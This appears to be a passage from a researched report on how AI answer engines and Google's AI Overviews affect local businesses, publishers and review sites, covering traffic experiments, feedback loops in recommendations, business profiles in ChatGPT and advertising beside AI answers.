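An answer with four names is closer to Zhou's version, in which several firms are prominent. Prominent firms still charge less than the rest, but all prices can now be higher than they would be if no firm were prominent. When checking another seller takes little effort, customers do worst if about half the firms are prominent, which would be five or six of the ten cafes. In Zhou's example with eight firms, the combined benefit to customers and firms changes by less than 0.1%, so most of what customers lose becomes profit for the firms.

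Prominence affects prices differently in other models. In *Simultaneous Search for Differentiated Products*, customers decide in advance which sellers to check, as someone might when opening all four cafes from an answer in separate tabs. The prominent firm then charges more than its rivals, but every firm charges less than it would if no firm were prominent, and customers benefit. Hanazono and Kudoh (2024), in *Prominence and Market Power*, find that a large firm charges more because customers keep encountering it, which allows small firms to raise their prices too.

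Prices may also affect which businesses get attention. Armstrong points out that when customers know prices in advance, they check the cheapest seller first if the sellers otherwise look alike. In the study of twenty retailers, answers that quoted a price led to about nine more visits per 1,000 to the named product than answers without one. A cafe with low prices could benefit if assistants mention them.

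In the models of prominence, all customers start with the same firm or group of firms. If an assistant names different cafes to different people, each cafe comes first for some customers and later for others. Variation between answers should then spread demand and also weaken the effect on prices.

### When popularity feeds on itself

A cafe that an assistant recommends gets more customers, some of whom write reviews. In Bali, venues with more reviews were more likely to appear in answers, so those new reviews could lead to more recommendations. A small early lead might then grow into a large one, whether or not the cafe is any better than its competitors.

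Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, showed that this can happen with music. In two experiments, they invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 participants per experiment, and every song started with no downloads.

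Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs, judged by the independent group's choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere. Most cafes are presumably of middling quality too, and their success may depend heavily on who happened to notice them early.

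The inequality was greater in the second experiment, where the page listed songs in order of downloads instead of at random. Salganik and colleagues interpret this as stronger social influence. But a popular song also had a better place on the page, which would attract clicks even if nobody cared what others had chosen. An assistant that names popular cafes combines social influence and placement in the same way.

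False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) secretly reversed the songs' popularity for some of 12,207 participants, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. The false ranking was self-fulfilling for most songs, but the very best eventually recovered.

Recovery depends on enough people ignoring the crowd. Van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can catch up from far behind. A substantial number of people choose it on its merits, which makes it look more popular, and others follow. Customers who check reviews and photographs before choosing a cafe could help a better one catch up in this way. The assistants may respond more slowly, because a cafe that disappoints people still collects reviews. If the number of reviews matters more than the rating, as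 it seemed to in Bali, bad reviews could help keep that cafe in the answers.

How quickly a lead grows also depends on how strongly recommendations follow reviews. Suppose one cafe has 100 reviews and another has 200, and their customers are equally likely to write reviews. If the assistant recommends the cafes in proportion to their reviews, the larger one gets two-thirds of the new customers and of the new reviews, so on average the ratio of their reviews stays at two to one. If recommendations follow the square of the review count, the larger cafe gets 80% and the ratio grows. If they follow the square root, it gets 59% and the ratio gradually shrinks.

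In the restaurant audit, busy chain outlets received a smaller share of recommendations than of visits, partly because an answer can name each restaurant only once. This points towards the weaker link. Physical limits also weaken the link. Any number of people can download a song, but a 30-seat cafe fills up, and customers who cannot get a table go elsewhere and may review that place instead.

Simulations of shopping and streaming recommendations also find that the outcome depends on the system. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), repeated recommendations led individuals to buy a wider range of products, but under most systems total sales became concentrated on fewer products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that individuals' choices narrowed over time under every system it tested, while the concentration of total demand varied.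 These systems learn directly from what each user picks. An assistant that finds cafes through web search can detect a cafe's popularity only when someone writes about it, so that popularity probably affects later recommendations more slowly, and it has no effect if the cafe's happy customers never post anything.

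## What happens to the publishers and review sites behind the answers?

Search engines and websites have long depended on each other. A local food blog lets Google index its pages for free, and in return Google sends it readers, who see its adverts, sign up for its newsletter or remember its name. An answer engine draws on the same pages, but people who get what they need from the answer have little reason to visit the blog.

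Many local blogs, newspapers and review sites are small businesses themselves, so losing readers directly cuts their income. Assistants also rely on them to choose which other businesses to recommend. In Bali, for example, the sources assistants cited most included TripAdvisor and the regional guide The Honeycombers. If a guide like that closes, a new cafe has one fewer place to get noticed.

### Hiding the overview

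The best evidence on lost visits comes from a field experiment. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States in January 2026 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

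The extension left Google's results unchanged for 396 randomly chosen people. For another 374, it removed any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so few of them can have guessed what the study was about and changed their behavior as a result.

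Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. The extension detected these overviews before hiding them, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in both groups. The table shows per-search averages from the April draft.

| | Overviews left in place | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches with an overview** | | |
| Clicks on unpaid links | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share with no such click | 72% | 54% |
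| Clicks on adverts | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Searches without an overview** | | |
| Clicks on unpaid links | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Share with no such click | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks on adverts | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid links by 38% and made a zero-click search 33% more likely. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the June revision's estimates as 39.8% and 34.5%. The lower half of the table serves as a check, since it covers pages where the extension changed nothing, and the two groups behaved almost identically on them.

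Most searches had no overview, so the total loss of traffic was smaller than the loss on searches that had one. Across all searches, people clicked an unpaid link an average of 0.52 times per search with overviews in place, 19% less often than the 0.64 times without them. They did not make up for this by searching more often.

The overviews affected clicks only when they were at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. There, the first unpaid result got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. A small site in first place therefore lost about half its clicks from those searches. However, Google decides where to put each overview, so those lower down may have appeared for different kinds of questions, which could explain why they didn't affect clicks.

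The effect was clear only for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, according to PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the June revision. For searches aimed at a particular website or at buying something, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero, though they had fewer of these searches to work with. An article on how to choose a plumber is therefore more exposed to this effect than a plumber's own website.

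Participants rated their satisfaction with Google at about four out of five whether or not they had seen overviews, and their ratings for the quality of the information and the ease of finding it were also the same. Agarwal told Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that a survey at the end of two weeks could miss small gains in convenience. Saving ten seconds on a search could still help the user, even if it is hard to remember a week later. The result for adverts is also uncertain, because people clicked on them only about twice per 100 affected searches.

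After two weeks, the researchers swapped which group saw overviews. About 60% of participants kept the extension, and the results were consistent with those from the first two weeks. The study covers only desktop computers, but people often look for a cafe on a phone, where an overview probably fills more of the screen.

### Why the AI Mode result is only suggestive

People sent to AI Mode clicked an average of 0.36 unpaid links per search, compared with 0.52 for those who used Google as normal. That suggests an even larger loss for publishers, but the comparison is no longer a fair experiment because many participants in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or bypassed it with another one. Those who stayed may have seldom clicked on links anyway.

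Agarwal and Sen also had to count each AI Mode conversation as one search, even though a conversation can include several questions. This would tend to overstate clicks per search, so it cannot explain why the number was low.

The participants had not chosen AI Mode, and the extension sent all their searches there, even when they were looking for a particular website. They rated their satisfaction at 2.9 out of five. People who choose AI Mode for suitable questions may be more satisfied, and may click more or less often.

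### Evidence from ordinary browsing

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found a similar pattern without changing what people saw. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,879 searches by 900 US adults in March 2025, about 18% of which produced an overview. People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session more often after seeing an overview (26% against 16%).

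Google produces overviews more often for long queries and for questions, and people might click less on those searches even without an overview. The difference remained after Pew adjusted for the length and wording of the query. Pew collected the results pages in April, so some users who searched in March may have seen a different page. Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports.

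The experiment suggests that Pew's comparison was roughly right. Among people who used Google as normal, clicks were 40% lower on searches with an overview than on those without (0.38 against 0.63), which is close to the experiment's estimate of a 38% reduction due to the overviews themselves. Without an overview, the kinds of search that trigger one would apparently attract about as many clicks as other searches.

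Links inside an overview make up for little of the loss. Agarwal and Sen report that these links accounted for about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. Pew's figures suggest a smaller share, but Pew counted only the first three sources in each overview.

### The Wikipedia study

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the timing of the launch instead. Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, before doing so in most other countries. The researchers compared monthly visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles with those to the German and French versions of the same articles. Each comparison covered about half a million articles.

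After the launch, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French. The researchers estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

A 5% loss is compatible with the experiment's 40% because the 40% applies only to searches that show an overview. If overviews appeared on 18% of searches, as in Pew's data, and cut clicks on those by 40%, the total loss would be about 7%. Many readers of English Wikipedia also live outside the United States, which would lower the average loss further.

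The estimate depends heavily on which languages are used for comparison. An earlier version, from February 2026, compared all visits to English articles with those to Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese ones, and put the loss at about 15%. The newer version also includes a comparison with Japanese alone, which gives a loss of 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan trust this comparison less, because Japanese Wikipedia's readers differ more from English Wikipedia's and the data cover a shorter period.

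Readership in two languages can also diverge for unrelated reasons. The German result holds only if any such divergence after the launch was less than about 40% of the largest change before it, and the French result only if it was less than about 35%. The study is therefore good evidence that overviews reduced visits, but weaker evidence of how many visits were lost.

### Were the lost visits worth having?

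Google's head of search, Liz Reid, has responded by describing the remaining clicks as "higher-quality", meaning that people who still visit a site after reading an overview are more interested in it. In August 2025, she also wrote that the total volume of clicks was "relatively stable", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

The experiment directly tests the claim about quality. PPC Land reports that people who saw overviews and people who didn't spent similar amounts of time on the page, and were about equally likely to press the back button or to leave within ten seconds without doing anything. If overviews mainly removed visits from people who would have glanced at a page and left, the remaining visits should have been longer on average, so the lost visits seem to have been about as engaged as the others.

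The researchers' registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), listed time on the page as a main outcome before they collected any data, so they could not have picked it afterwards because it contradicted Google. But time on a page is a rough measure, and the study did not record purchases or subscriptions. Visitors who arrive after reading an overview could still be more likely to buy.

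Reid's claim about total volume could be true even though each search now leads to fewer visits. If clicks per search fell by 19%, as they did in the experiment, Google would need about 23% more searches to send websites the same number of visitors. Visits could also shift greatly between websites while the total stayed stable. Google has the data to settle both questions and could run the same experiment on millions of users.

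### Small sites and large ones

The experiment had too few participants to show whether small websites lose more than large ones. The best evidence on this is about chatbots rather than overviews. Brett Hollenbeck, who studied the Texas hotels, and three other marketing researchers followed 2,041 people who began using ChatGPT or a similar tool in 2023 and compared them with people who had not yet started. UCLA Anderson Review describes the results.

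For about five months, the new users searched as much as before. Their use of search engines then gradually fell, eventually by 21.7%. They asked search engines far fewer questions, but still used them to find websites they knew by name.

The researchers ranked websites by traffic and divided them into four groups with equal traffic. The top group contained seven websites, and the bottom group about 4.5 million. Traffic to the bottom group fell by 41.8%, while the 500 largest sites had no significant decline. One likely reason is that people visit a large site because they know its name, but usually come across a small one, such as a local blog, when they search for an answer.

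These data are from 2022 and 2023, when chatbots were much less accurate. Early adopters may also change their browsing for other reasons, and the study counted browsers' requests to load pages rather than readers.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) mentions the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell by 90%, and the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. These cases are extreme. In a survey of premium publishers by the trade body Digital Content Next, the median decline in visits from Google was 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier.

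Overviews don't explain all of the decline. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the marketing agency Seer Interactive found that people also clicked 41% less often than a year earlier on searches without an overview. The cause of that drop is unclear.

Overviews cite some sites that people would otherwise be unlikely to find. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026, and nearly 30% of the websites cited in the overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. A small blog could gain some recognition this way, but not much income, because people rarely click on the citations. At least half of the cited pages carried display adverts, which earn money only when someone opens the page.

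### Payment instead of visitors

Some large publishers have begun to make up for lost visitors with licensing fees, which AI companies pay to use their content. At People Inc., which owns *People* magazine and the recipe site Allrecipes, digital advertising revenue fell by 8% while licensing revenue rose by 49% to $52.7 million (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*).

Local publishers are much less likely to get such deals. Sen told Seufert that about 20 major international outlets had licensing agreements with Google. Seufert argues that a niche site with little content has almost nothing to bargain with, because an AI company needs large amounts of data. In ordinary search, a blog with 200 posts about one town could rank first for questions about that town.

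Agarwal and Sen add that a licensing fee does not replace the full value of a visit. A reader who opens a local newspaper's article may later subscribe, and the paper learns what its audience wants. Licensing could also leave a publisher dependent on the company that took its readers.

Publishers can also try to withhold their content, and Britain's competition authority has ordered Google to let them. But a site that opts out alone gains little, because Google can still write the overview from other pages, and people will still click less on the results underneath. Opting out would bring readers back only if so many sites did it that the overviews became worse or disappeared.

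### Yelp in 2026

AI assistants can condense hundreds of reviews into a sentence, which may give people less reason to visit review sites. On Yelp's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, chief executive Jeremy Stoppelman said that Google's overviews had some effect on Yelp's search traffic, but that it was muted in the context of overall results (Edgeman, 2026, *Yelp Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Yelp also gets visitors through its own app and a partnership with Apple.

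Yelp's total revenue fell by 1% to $371 million. Clicks on its adverts fell by 8%, and advertising revenue from restaurants, shops and similar businesses fell by 13%. Yelp's executives mainly blamed weak consumer demand. But they have an interest in reassuring investors, and Stoppelman gave no figure for the lost traffic, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall AI answers caused.

Yelp also earns money by licensing data to AI companies, including OpenAI and Meta. People can request quotes from local tradespeople through Yelp without leaving ChatGPT, and Stoppelman said this contributed to a rise of about 10% in such requests. A plumber listed on Yelp may get a customer who never opened Yelp's website.

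Licensing is still a small part of Yelp's business. It falls in a category that also includes food ordering and Hatch, a company Yelp acquired. The category brought in $34 million in the quarter. Hatch accounted for roughly $9 million of that, so licensing made up at most about 7% of Yelp's revenue.

Reddit, where people often ask for local recommendations, increased its advertising revenue by 54% even though visits from search fell by more than a million a week in October and the number of daily users stopped growing (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*). A large site with loyal users and a sales team can earn more from the audience it still has, which is much harder for a blog that depends on search for nearly all its readers.

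### Will people write fewer reviews?

If fewer people visit review sites, fewer may think of writing a review. Assistants would then have fewer recent reviews of local businesses to draw on. No study has yet measured this for restaurants or tradespeople, so the evidence comes from other kinds of website.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that volunteers contribute more to Wikipedia when more people read it. They also cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that language models reduced public knowledge sharing on question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other.

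Reviews may decline less than public answers to programming questions. A programmer who gets help from a chatbot no longer needs to post the question, so nobody writes a public answer, but a diner who finds a restaurant through a chatbot still eats there and may still want to review it. The extra reviews in the Yelp advertising experiment probably came from extra meals rather than extra page views. If AI answers reduce page views but not meals, the number of reviews might fall only slightly.

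AI answer engines could change where people write reviews more than how many they write. Someone who no longer opens Yelp to choose a restaurant is less likely to review it there, but may still use Google Maps for directions and leave a review on Google. Google would then have plenty of recent reviews, while assistants that cannot use them would rely on older material from elsewhere.

A shortage of new reviews would probably hurt independents most, since they depend on reviews more than chains do. Established businesses would at least keep the reviews they have, while new businesses would take even longer to start appearing in answers.

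### When the diner walks in anyway

When someone reads an AI answer instead of clicking through, the publisher loses a reader, but the recommended business may still get a customer. If someone asks for a quiet cafe, reads a name in the answer and walks there, the cafe gets the sale even though no website recorded a visit, while the blog that described the cafe as quiet gets nothing.

A publisher can lose less from an AI overview than a local business gains. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a typical website earns between $9 and $31 in advertising per thousand page views. Suppose a blog's guide to local cafes gets 1,000 visits a month from search, and an overview cuts that by 40%. The blog loses about $4 to $12 a month. If the overview also sends one of the cafes two extra customers a month, and each spends $8, the cafe takes in $16, more than the blog loses. But the cafe has no reason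 to pay the blog, and the blog may stop updating the guide.

The cafe's own website can also lose visits without hurting the cafe. Someone who only wants the opening hours can read them in the answer, if they are correct. A business that sells through its website has more to lose. If a small shop attracts buyers with an article on choosing hiking boots, and an overview answers the question instead, those readers may never see the boots it sells.

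The other cafes in the blog's guide may lose customers too. A reader who opens a list of fifteen cafes might choose the twelfth because they like its photograph. If an overview names only four of the fifteen, the other eleven lose that chance, even if the overview cites the guide.

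## Who decides which businesses can be named, and can a place be bought?

Local blogs and review sites supply much of the text behind AI answers, but other companies control whether customers see it. Their power over a small business comes from four sources, which different companies hold.

| What a company can control | Who controls it now | Can a small business do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where people ask by default | Mainly Google | Partly, if it has regulars or passing trade |
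| Maps, listings and reviews | Google, followed by Yelp and others | Hardly, because it cannot move its reviews to another site |
| Which names appear | The company that runs each assistant | No, though it can appear in several assistants |
| Booking and payment | Mostly platforms such as OpenTable, Yelp and Grubhub | Yes, for now |

### The search box people already have

Most people who need a plumber use the search box that came with their phone or browser, usually Google's, rather than choosing an answer engine each time. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine in Safari, according to evidence in the US government's case against Google.

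AI Overviews benefit from the same habit. Xu and colleagues point out that people have to decide to open a chatbot, whereas Google inserts overviews into searches they were already making. Google said in July 2025 that more than two billion people see them. A small business cannot change where its customers search by default. This matters more to a locksmith, who depends almost entirely on where people look in an emergency, than to a cafe on a busy street, which can survive on people walking past.

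### Listings and reviews

Google's business profiles are free, and owners can correct their address or opening hours. Customers add the ratings, photographs and reviews, which stay with Google. An owner with 400 Google reviews who would rather rely on another site has to start there with none.

Gemini now draws on the same listings through Google's map data. According to a Google help page, owners can also connect their profile to the Gemini app and ask questions about it. This feature is for managing the profile, not for getting the business recommended by Gemini.

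The source of ChatGPT's local data is less clear, and OpenAI does not publish the details. BrightLocal's chief executive argues that ChatGPT has no access to Google's reviews. The website builder Zarla got the opposite impression from its own checks, in which the businesses ChatGPT named came with star ratings and review counts that matched their Google profiles. Dynamic Business, in *OpenAI just made it free to claim your business a profile* (2026), also lists Google's profiles among ChatGPT's most heavily used sources, alongside Microsoft's Bing Places. Both sides could be partly right if ChatGPT is picking up Google's ratings from other websites that copy them.

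Zarla also found that ChatGPT gave stable lists when asked again, but Chen and Koudas found that the lists from two identical requests shared only 23% of their names. Zarla may therefore have run too few checks to rely on, although Chen and Koudas used a developer interface, not the consumer app. If ChatGPT relies on Google's ratings, a cafe with few Google reviews starts at a disadvantage in ChatGPT's answers too.

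Yelp is the main alternative supplier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports Yelp's claim that the major AI platforms cite it 3.4 times as often as its closest competitor in local discovery. Yelp has good reason to publicise this figure because it sells data to AI companies and advertising to restaurants.

A business fully controls only its own website. OpenAI states in its *Publishers and Developers* FAQ that any public website can appear in ChatGPT's search results. It advises owners not to block its search crawler, the program that reads pages for these results. If a site blocks the crawler, ChatGPT may still show the page's title and a link, but not a summary. Some owners may be blocking the crawler without realising, because a web designer or hosting company chose the settings.

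### Choosing the names

The company that runs an assistant also decides how it picks a few businesses from everything it finds. Fea notes in *Does ChatGPT recommend businesses like yours?* that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all publish some information about where their local answers come from, but none publishes a formula for ranking businesses. An owner whose business disappears from the answers therefore has no published rule to check and usually can't find out what changed.

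Google also decides which searches get an AI answer, and it describes its criteria only in general terms. Among the popular searches that Xu and colleagues collected, 64.7% of those phrased as questions produced an AI answer, compared with 9.5% of the rest. Someone who types "how do I find a good plumber" is thus much more likely to see one than someone who types "plumber Denver".

Even when a business's website is correct, an overview may describe the business incorrectly. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 statements and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the statements, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not support another 7.0%. Few of these searches concerned local businesses, but an overview could make the same kind of error about a cafe's closing time.

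### Bookings without leaving the chat

Until recently, assistants only recommended businesses. In June 2026, the delivery company Grubhub began letting people find and order meals through ChatGPT, as Cansler (2026) reported in *Wonder-owned Grubhub launches ChatGPT ordering integration*. Yelp followed on 10 August with restaurant reservations and waiting lists, according to PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026). To reserve a table, the user picks a time and party size, adds contact details and confirms in the same conversation.

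The booking site OpenTable's ChatGPT integration started on the same day. In September, its first full month, 190,000 people sat down at tables booked through it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenTable's ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026). OpenTable works with about 60,000 restaurants, so the average was roughly three diners per restaurant that month. Some of those diners would presumably have booked the same table another way.

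A restaurant that takes bookings only by phone can still appear in an AI answer, and customers can still call. It will lose some people who prefer to book online, but joining a platform costs money. If a delivery platform takes 20% of a $30 order, for example, the restaurant pays $6 on each sale, including sales to regulars who would otherwise have ordered directly.

OpenAI has little control over payment so far. *ChatGPT takes on Google with new business profiles* (Lacsina, 2026) notes that OpenAI dropped an earlier feature for completing purchases inside ChatGPT. Buyers currently go to the seller's own website, although OpenAI is working with Visa on payments by AI agents, according to *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026). If agents start to pay for things, a business that does not accept their payments could lose the sale even after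 the assistant has chosen it.

### Google's own reviews first

A company that controls both the search page and one source of reviews can favour its own reviews, a practice called self-preferencing. *Does Google Content Degrade Google Search?* (2015) tested whether this was bad for users. Michael Luca, who studied Yelp's rounded ratings, wrote it with the law professor Tim Wu and members of Yelp's data science team.

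At the time, Google answered local searches with a prominent map and a list of businesses that linked only to Google's own reviews. The researchers showed some people this page and others a version whose list drew on the review sites, such as Yelp and TripAdvisor, that ranked highest in Google's ordinary results. People were roughly 40% more likely to click on the second list.

Yelp helped to produce that result and stood to gain from it. The participants also clicked on pictures of results pages rather than actually choosing somewhere to eat. But they were randomly assigned, so the difference in clicks is hard to dismiss. The experiment would be harder to repeat with AI answers, because a sentence about a cafe may blend several sources, and a reader cannot easily tell which review sites the company left out.

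Yelp sued Google in federal court in California in August 2024, alleging that Google used its dominance in general search to take over local search. In 2025, a judge allowed part of the case to go ahead.

European regulators have pursued self-preferencing for longer. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Digital Markets Act, a newer EU law for the largest platforms, bans the practice outright. In March 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Google was breaking that ban by treating its own services, such as hotel and flight results, better than those of competitors.

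The Commission opened a separate investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or letting them refuse. A cafe would benefit only indirectly, if the outcome kept local guides in business. Publishers have had mixed results in the United States. Xu and colleagues note that courts there have acknowledged the harm to publishers, but Sterling (2026) reported in October that Google had beaten a lawsuit over AI Overviews.

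The main American case concerns default search engines instead. A federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through its payments to companies such as Apple. The remedies, announced in September 2025, ban exclusive deals for Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and require Google to share some search data with competitors. Google kept Chrome and can still pay to be the default, but an order in December 2025 limited such deals to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

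These remedies could help a rival assistant reach more people and improve its web search, but Google would keep Maps and its reviews, which matter more for deciding which cafe to recommend.

### Claiming a profile in ChatGPT

OpenAI began building its own directory on 10 November 2026 with Businesses in ChatGPT. Owners claim a profile through a website called Business Hub and verify that they represent the business, which then gets a blue tick. They can then edit the business's description and prices. Shops can also upload a product feed, a file that lists each item with its price and availability.

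Both traditional local businesses and online businesses can claim profiles. Sterling verified a business by changing its web domain settings and then passed an identity check. There are other ways to verify, which matters to businesses without their own website.

The profile's dashboard shows how often ChatGPT mentions the business, how many people click through to its website, and which topics are common in those conversations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Business Profiles and Customer Agents to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI shows these figures only once activity reaches a certain level, to protect users' privacy. The owner of a cafe that ChatGPT rarely mentions has the most reason to check the figures but may therefore see none.

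Clicks are also a poor measure of how many customers an assistant sends, because few of the visits that follow a recommendation come through the assistant's link. A cafe owner who sees 30 mentions in a month cannot judge whether that is good without knowing how many people asked for a cafe nearby.

Eligible businesses can also set up a Business Agent, a chatbot that answers customers' questions using information the business supplies. It must identify itself as AI and keep its prices accurate, and the user must approve any purchase. For now, OpenAI offers agents only to online shops and online services in the United States, so a cafe or plumber can have a profile but not an agent.

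### Does claiming a profile help?

On its product page, OpenAI invites business owners to "understand and shape how you show up". It says there only that ChatGPT "may use" their details to answer questions, and doesn't promise more recommendations.

EconoTimes reports that the company has said more firmly that claiming a profile neither influences ChatGPT's independent recommendations nor guarantees better placement. Having no influence is different from guaranteeing nothing, because a profile could improve a cafe's chances without guaranteeing it a better place. Sterling suspects that a profile does improve those chances.

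The statements are consistent if OpenAI gives no bonus for claiming a profile but lets the assistant read what is in it. Suppose someone asks for a quiet cafe with wifi, and no website says that a particular cafe is quiet or has wifi. If its owner adds both details to the profile and ChatGPT retrieves them, the cafe is more likely to be named than before, even though the blue tick itself doesn't help. The Bali audit found that venues with websites and listed prices were more likely to appear, which would fit this explanation, but the audit predates the profiles. Nobody has yet published a comparison of businesses before and after they claimed one.

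Claiming a profile is free and probably worth an hour of an owner's time, if only to correct mistakes. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT, Letting Companies Claim Profiles* (2026) that profiles and agents cost nothing at launch, but that OpenAI's vice president of monetisation, Benji Shomair, did not rule out charging later.

Neely (2026), in *Business representation inside ChatGPT*, expects a repeat of what happened with Google's listings and online marketplaces, where "a platform turned a free listing into a paid channel". This overstates what Google did, because its business profiles are still free after many years. Google sells space above and among the free listings, and OpenAI has already started to sell space next to its answers.

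### Adverts under the answer

A business can pay for a labelled advert below ChatGPT's answer, but according to OpenAI it cannot pay to appear in the answer itself. When OpenAI introduced adverts, it promised that answers would always remain "independent and unbiased". Constantin, citing the trade publication Digiday, reports that OpenAI also says paying does not change how often ChatGPT recommends a business.

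OpenAI first sold adverts directly to a small group of companies and charged them per thousand views. In May 2026, it opened a self-service system to businesses of all sizes and added the option to pay per click (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Paying per click is safer for a small firm because it owes nothing if nobody clicks. At an invented price of $30 per 1,000 views, a firm paying for 1,000 views would spend $6 per visitor if five people clicked, but would still owe $30 if nobody did.

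Advertisers set a budget and a bid, and OpenAI's system determines when to show the advert, based partly on what the user is discussing. OpenAI offers new advertisers a $500 credit once they have spent $500, according to its advertiser page, *Advertise in ChatGPT*. Since September, Shopify merchants have also been able to advertise through Shopify's own tools, and OpenAI has been testing adverts that open a conversation with the advertiser's agent, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026).

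ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. Constantin reports that its revenue passed a rate of $1 billion a year in August and that it now has 100,000 advertisers. That averages about $10,000 a year per advertiser, roughly twice the cost of the standard package in the Yelp experiment. A few large brands probably account for much of the total, so the average is a poor guide to what a cafe would need to spend.

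Adverts are already common beside commercial answers. In *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive reports finding them in seven out of ten of the responses it was tracking in mid-2026. The agency presumably tracks questions that matter to its clients, so the share across all conversations must be much lower.

Adverts are separate from answers, but advertising can have a small indirect effect on which businesses appear in them. OpenAI's *Create ads for ChatGPT* requires an advertiser's page to be open to the company's search crawler as well as its advertising crawler. A shop that used to block the search crawler has to let it in before it can advertise, and its page can then appear in unpaid answers too. Advertising could therefore raise such a shop's visibility without OpenAI favouring it.

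During the pilot, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the adverts, but it gave no numbers. Trust is also a weak test of whether answers stay independent of advertising, because users cannot tell which businesses the assistant would have named without it.

### Adverts in other assistants

Google has shown adverts in AI Overviews since 2024 and began testing them in AI Mode in 2025. It labels them "Sponsored" and selects them through the same auction as its other search adverts, in which businesses usually pay per click. A small firm that already advertises on Google needs no new account. But when the tests began, Google placed these adverts automatically, so a firm could not choose to appear only beside AI answers.

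Ordinary search adverts also remain on pages with an overview, and Xu and colleagues found that some appear above it. A local business that paid for an advert can then appear first on the screen, followed by the AI answer and then the best unpaid result.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of advertising, and Perplexity was reported to be phasing out the adverts it had introduced in 2024, out of concern that they could damage users' trust. Without adverts, a small business can appear in these assistants' answers only if the assistant selects it. Established competitors can't outspend it there, but a new business can't buy a first chance to be seen either.

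### Paying for what used to be free

In the browser experiment, overviews reduced unpaid clicks but had no measurable effect on advert clicks. If that continues, sellers may have to pay for visitors they once got free.

In an invented example, an online shop's guide to hiking boots brings in 100 visitors a month from Google, and an AI overview takes away 40 of them. If one visitor in 20 buys a pair and each sale earns the shop $30 after costs, the shop loses two sales a month, or $60, which is $1.50 for each lost visit.

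If adverts cost $1 a click, the shop can replace the 40 visitors for $40 and keep $20 of the $60 profit. But its competitors have also lost visitors and bid in the same auction. If their bids push the price to $1.40, the shop would pay $56 and keep $4. It would sell as many boots as before, but most of the profit from those 40 visitors would go to Google. A shop with lower margins would stop bidding and lose the customers.

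Visitors gained through advertising may also be worth less, as they seemed to be in the Yelp experiment. But the browser experiment found a clear loss of unpaid clicks only for informational searches. Guides like the one on hiking boots are already affected, but there is no good evidence yet that a cafe or plumber has to advertise to replace clicks lost to overviews.

The incentive would remain even if OpenAI and Google never sold a place in an answer. A company that charges per click earns nothing when a user is happy with the free recommendations and ignores the adverts. It could increase its income by naming three businesses instead of five, or by shortening its descriptions, so that more users look further down to the adverts. Neither change would favour a particular advertiser, so the company could make either without breaking a promise that advertisers do not influence answers.

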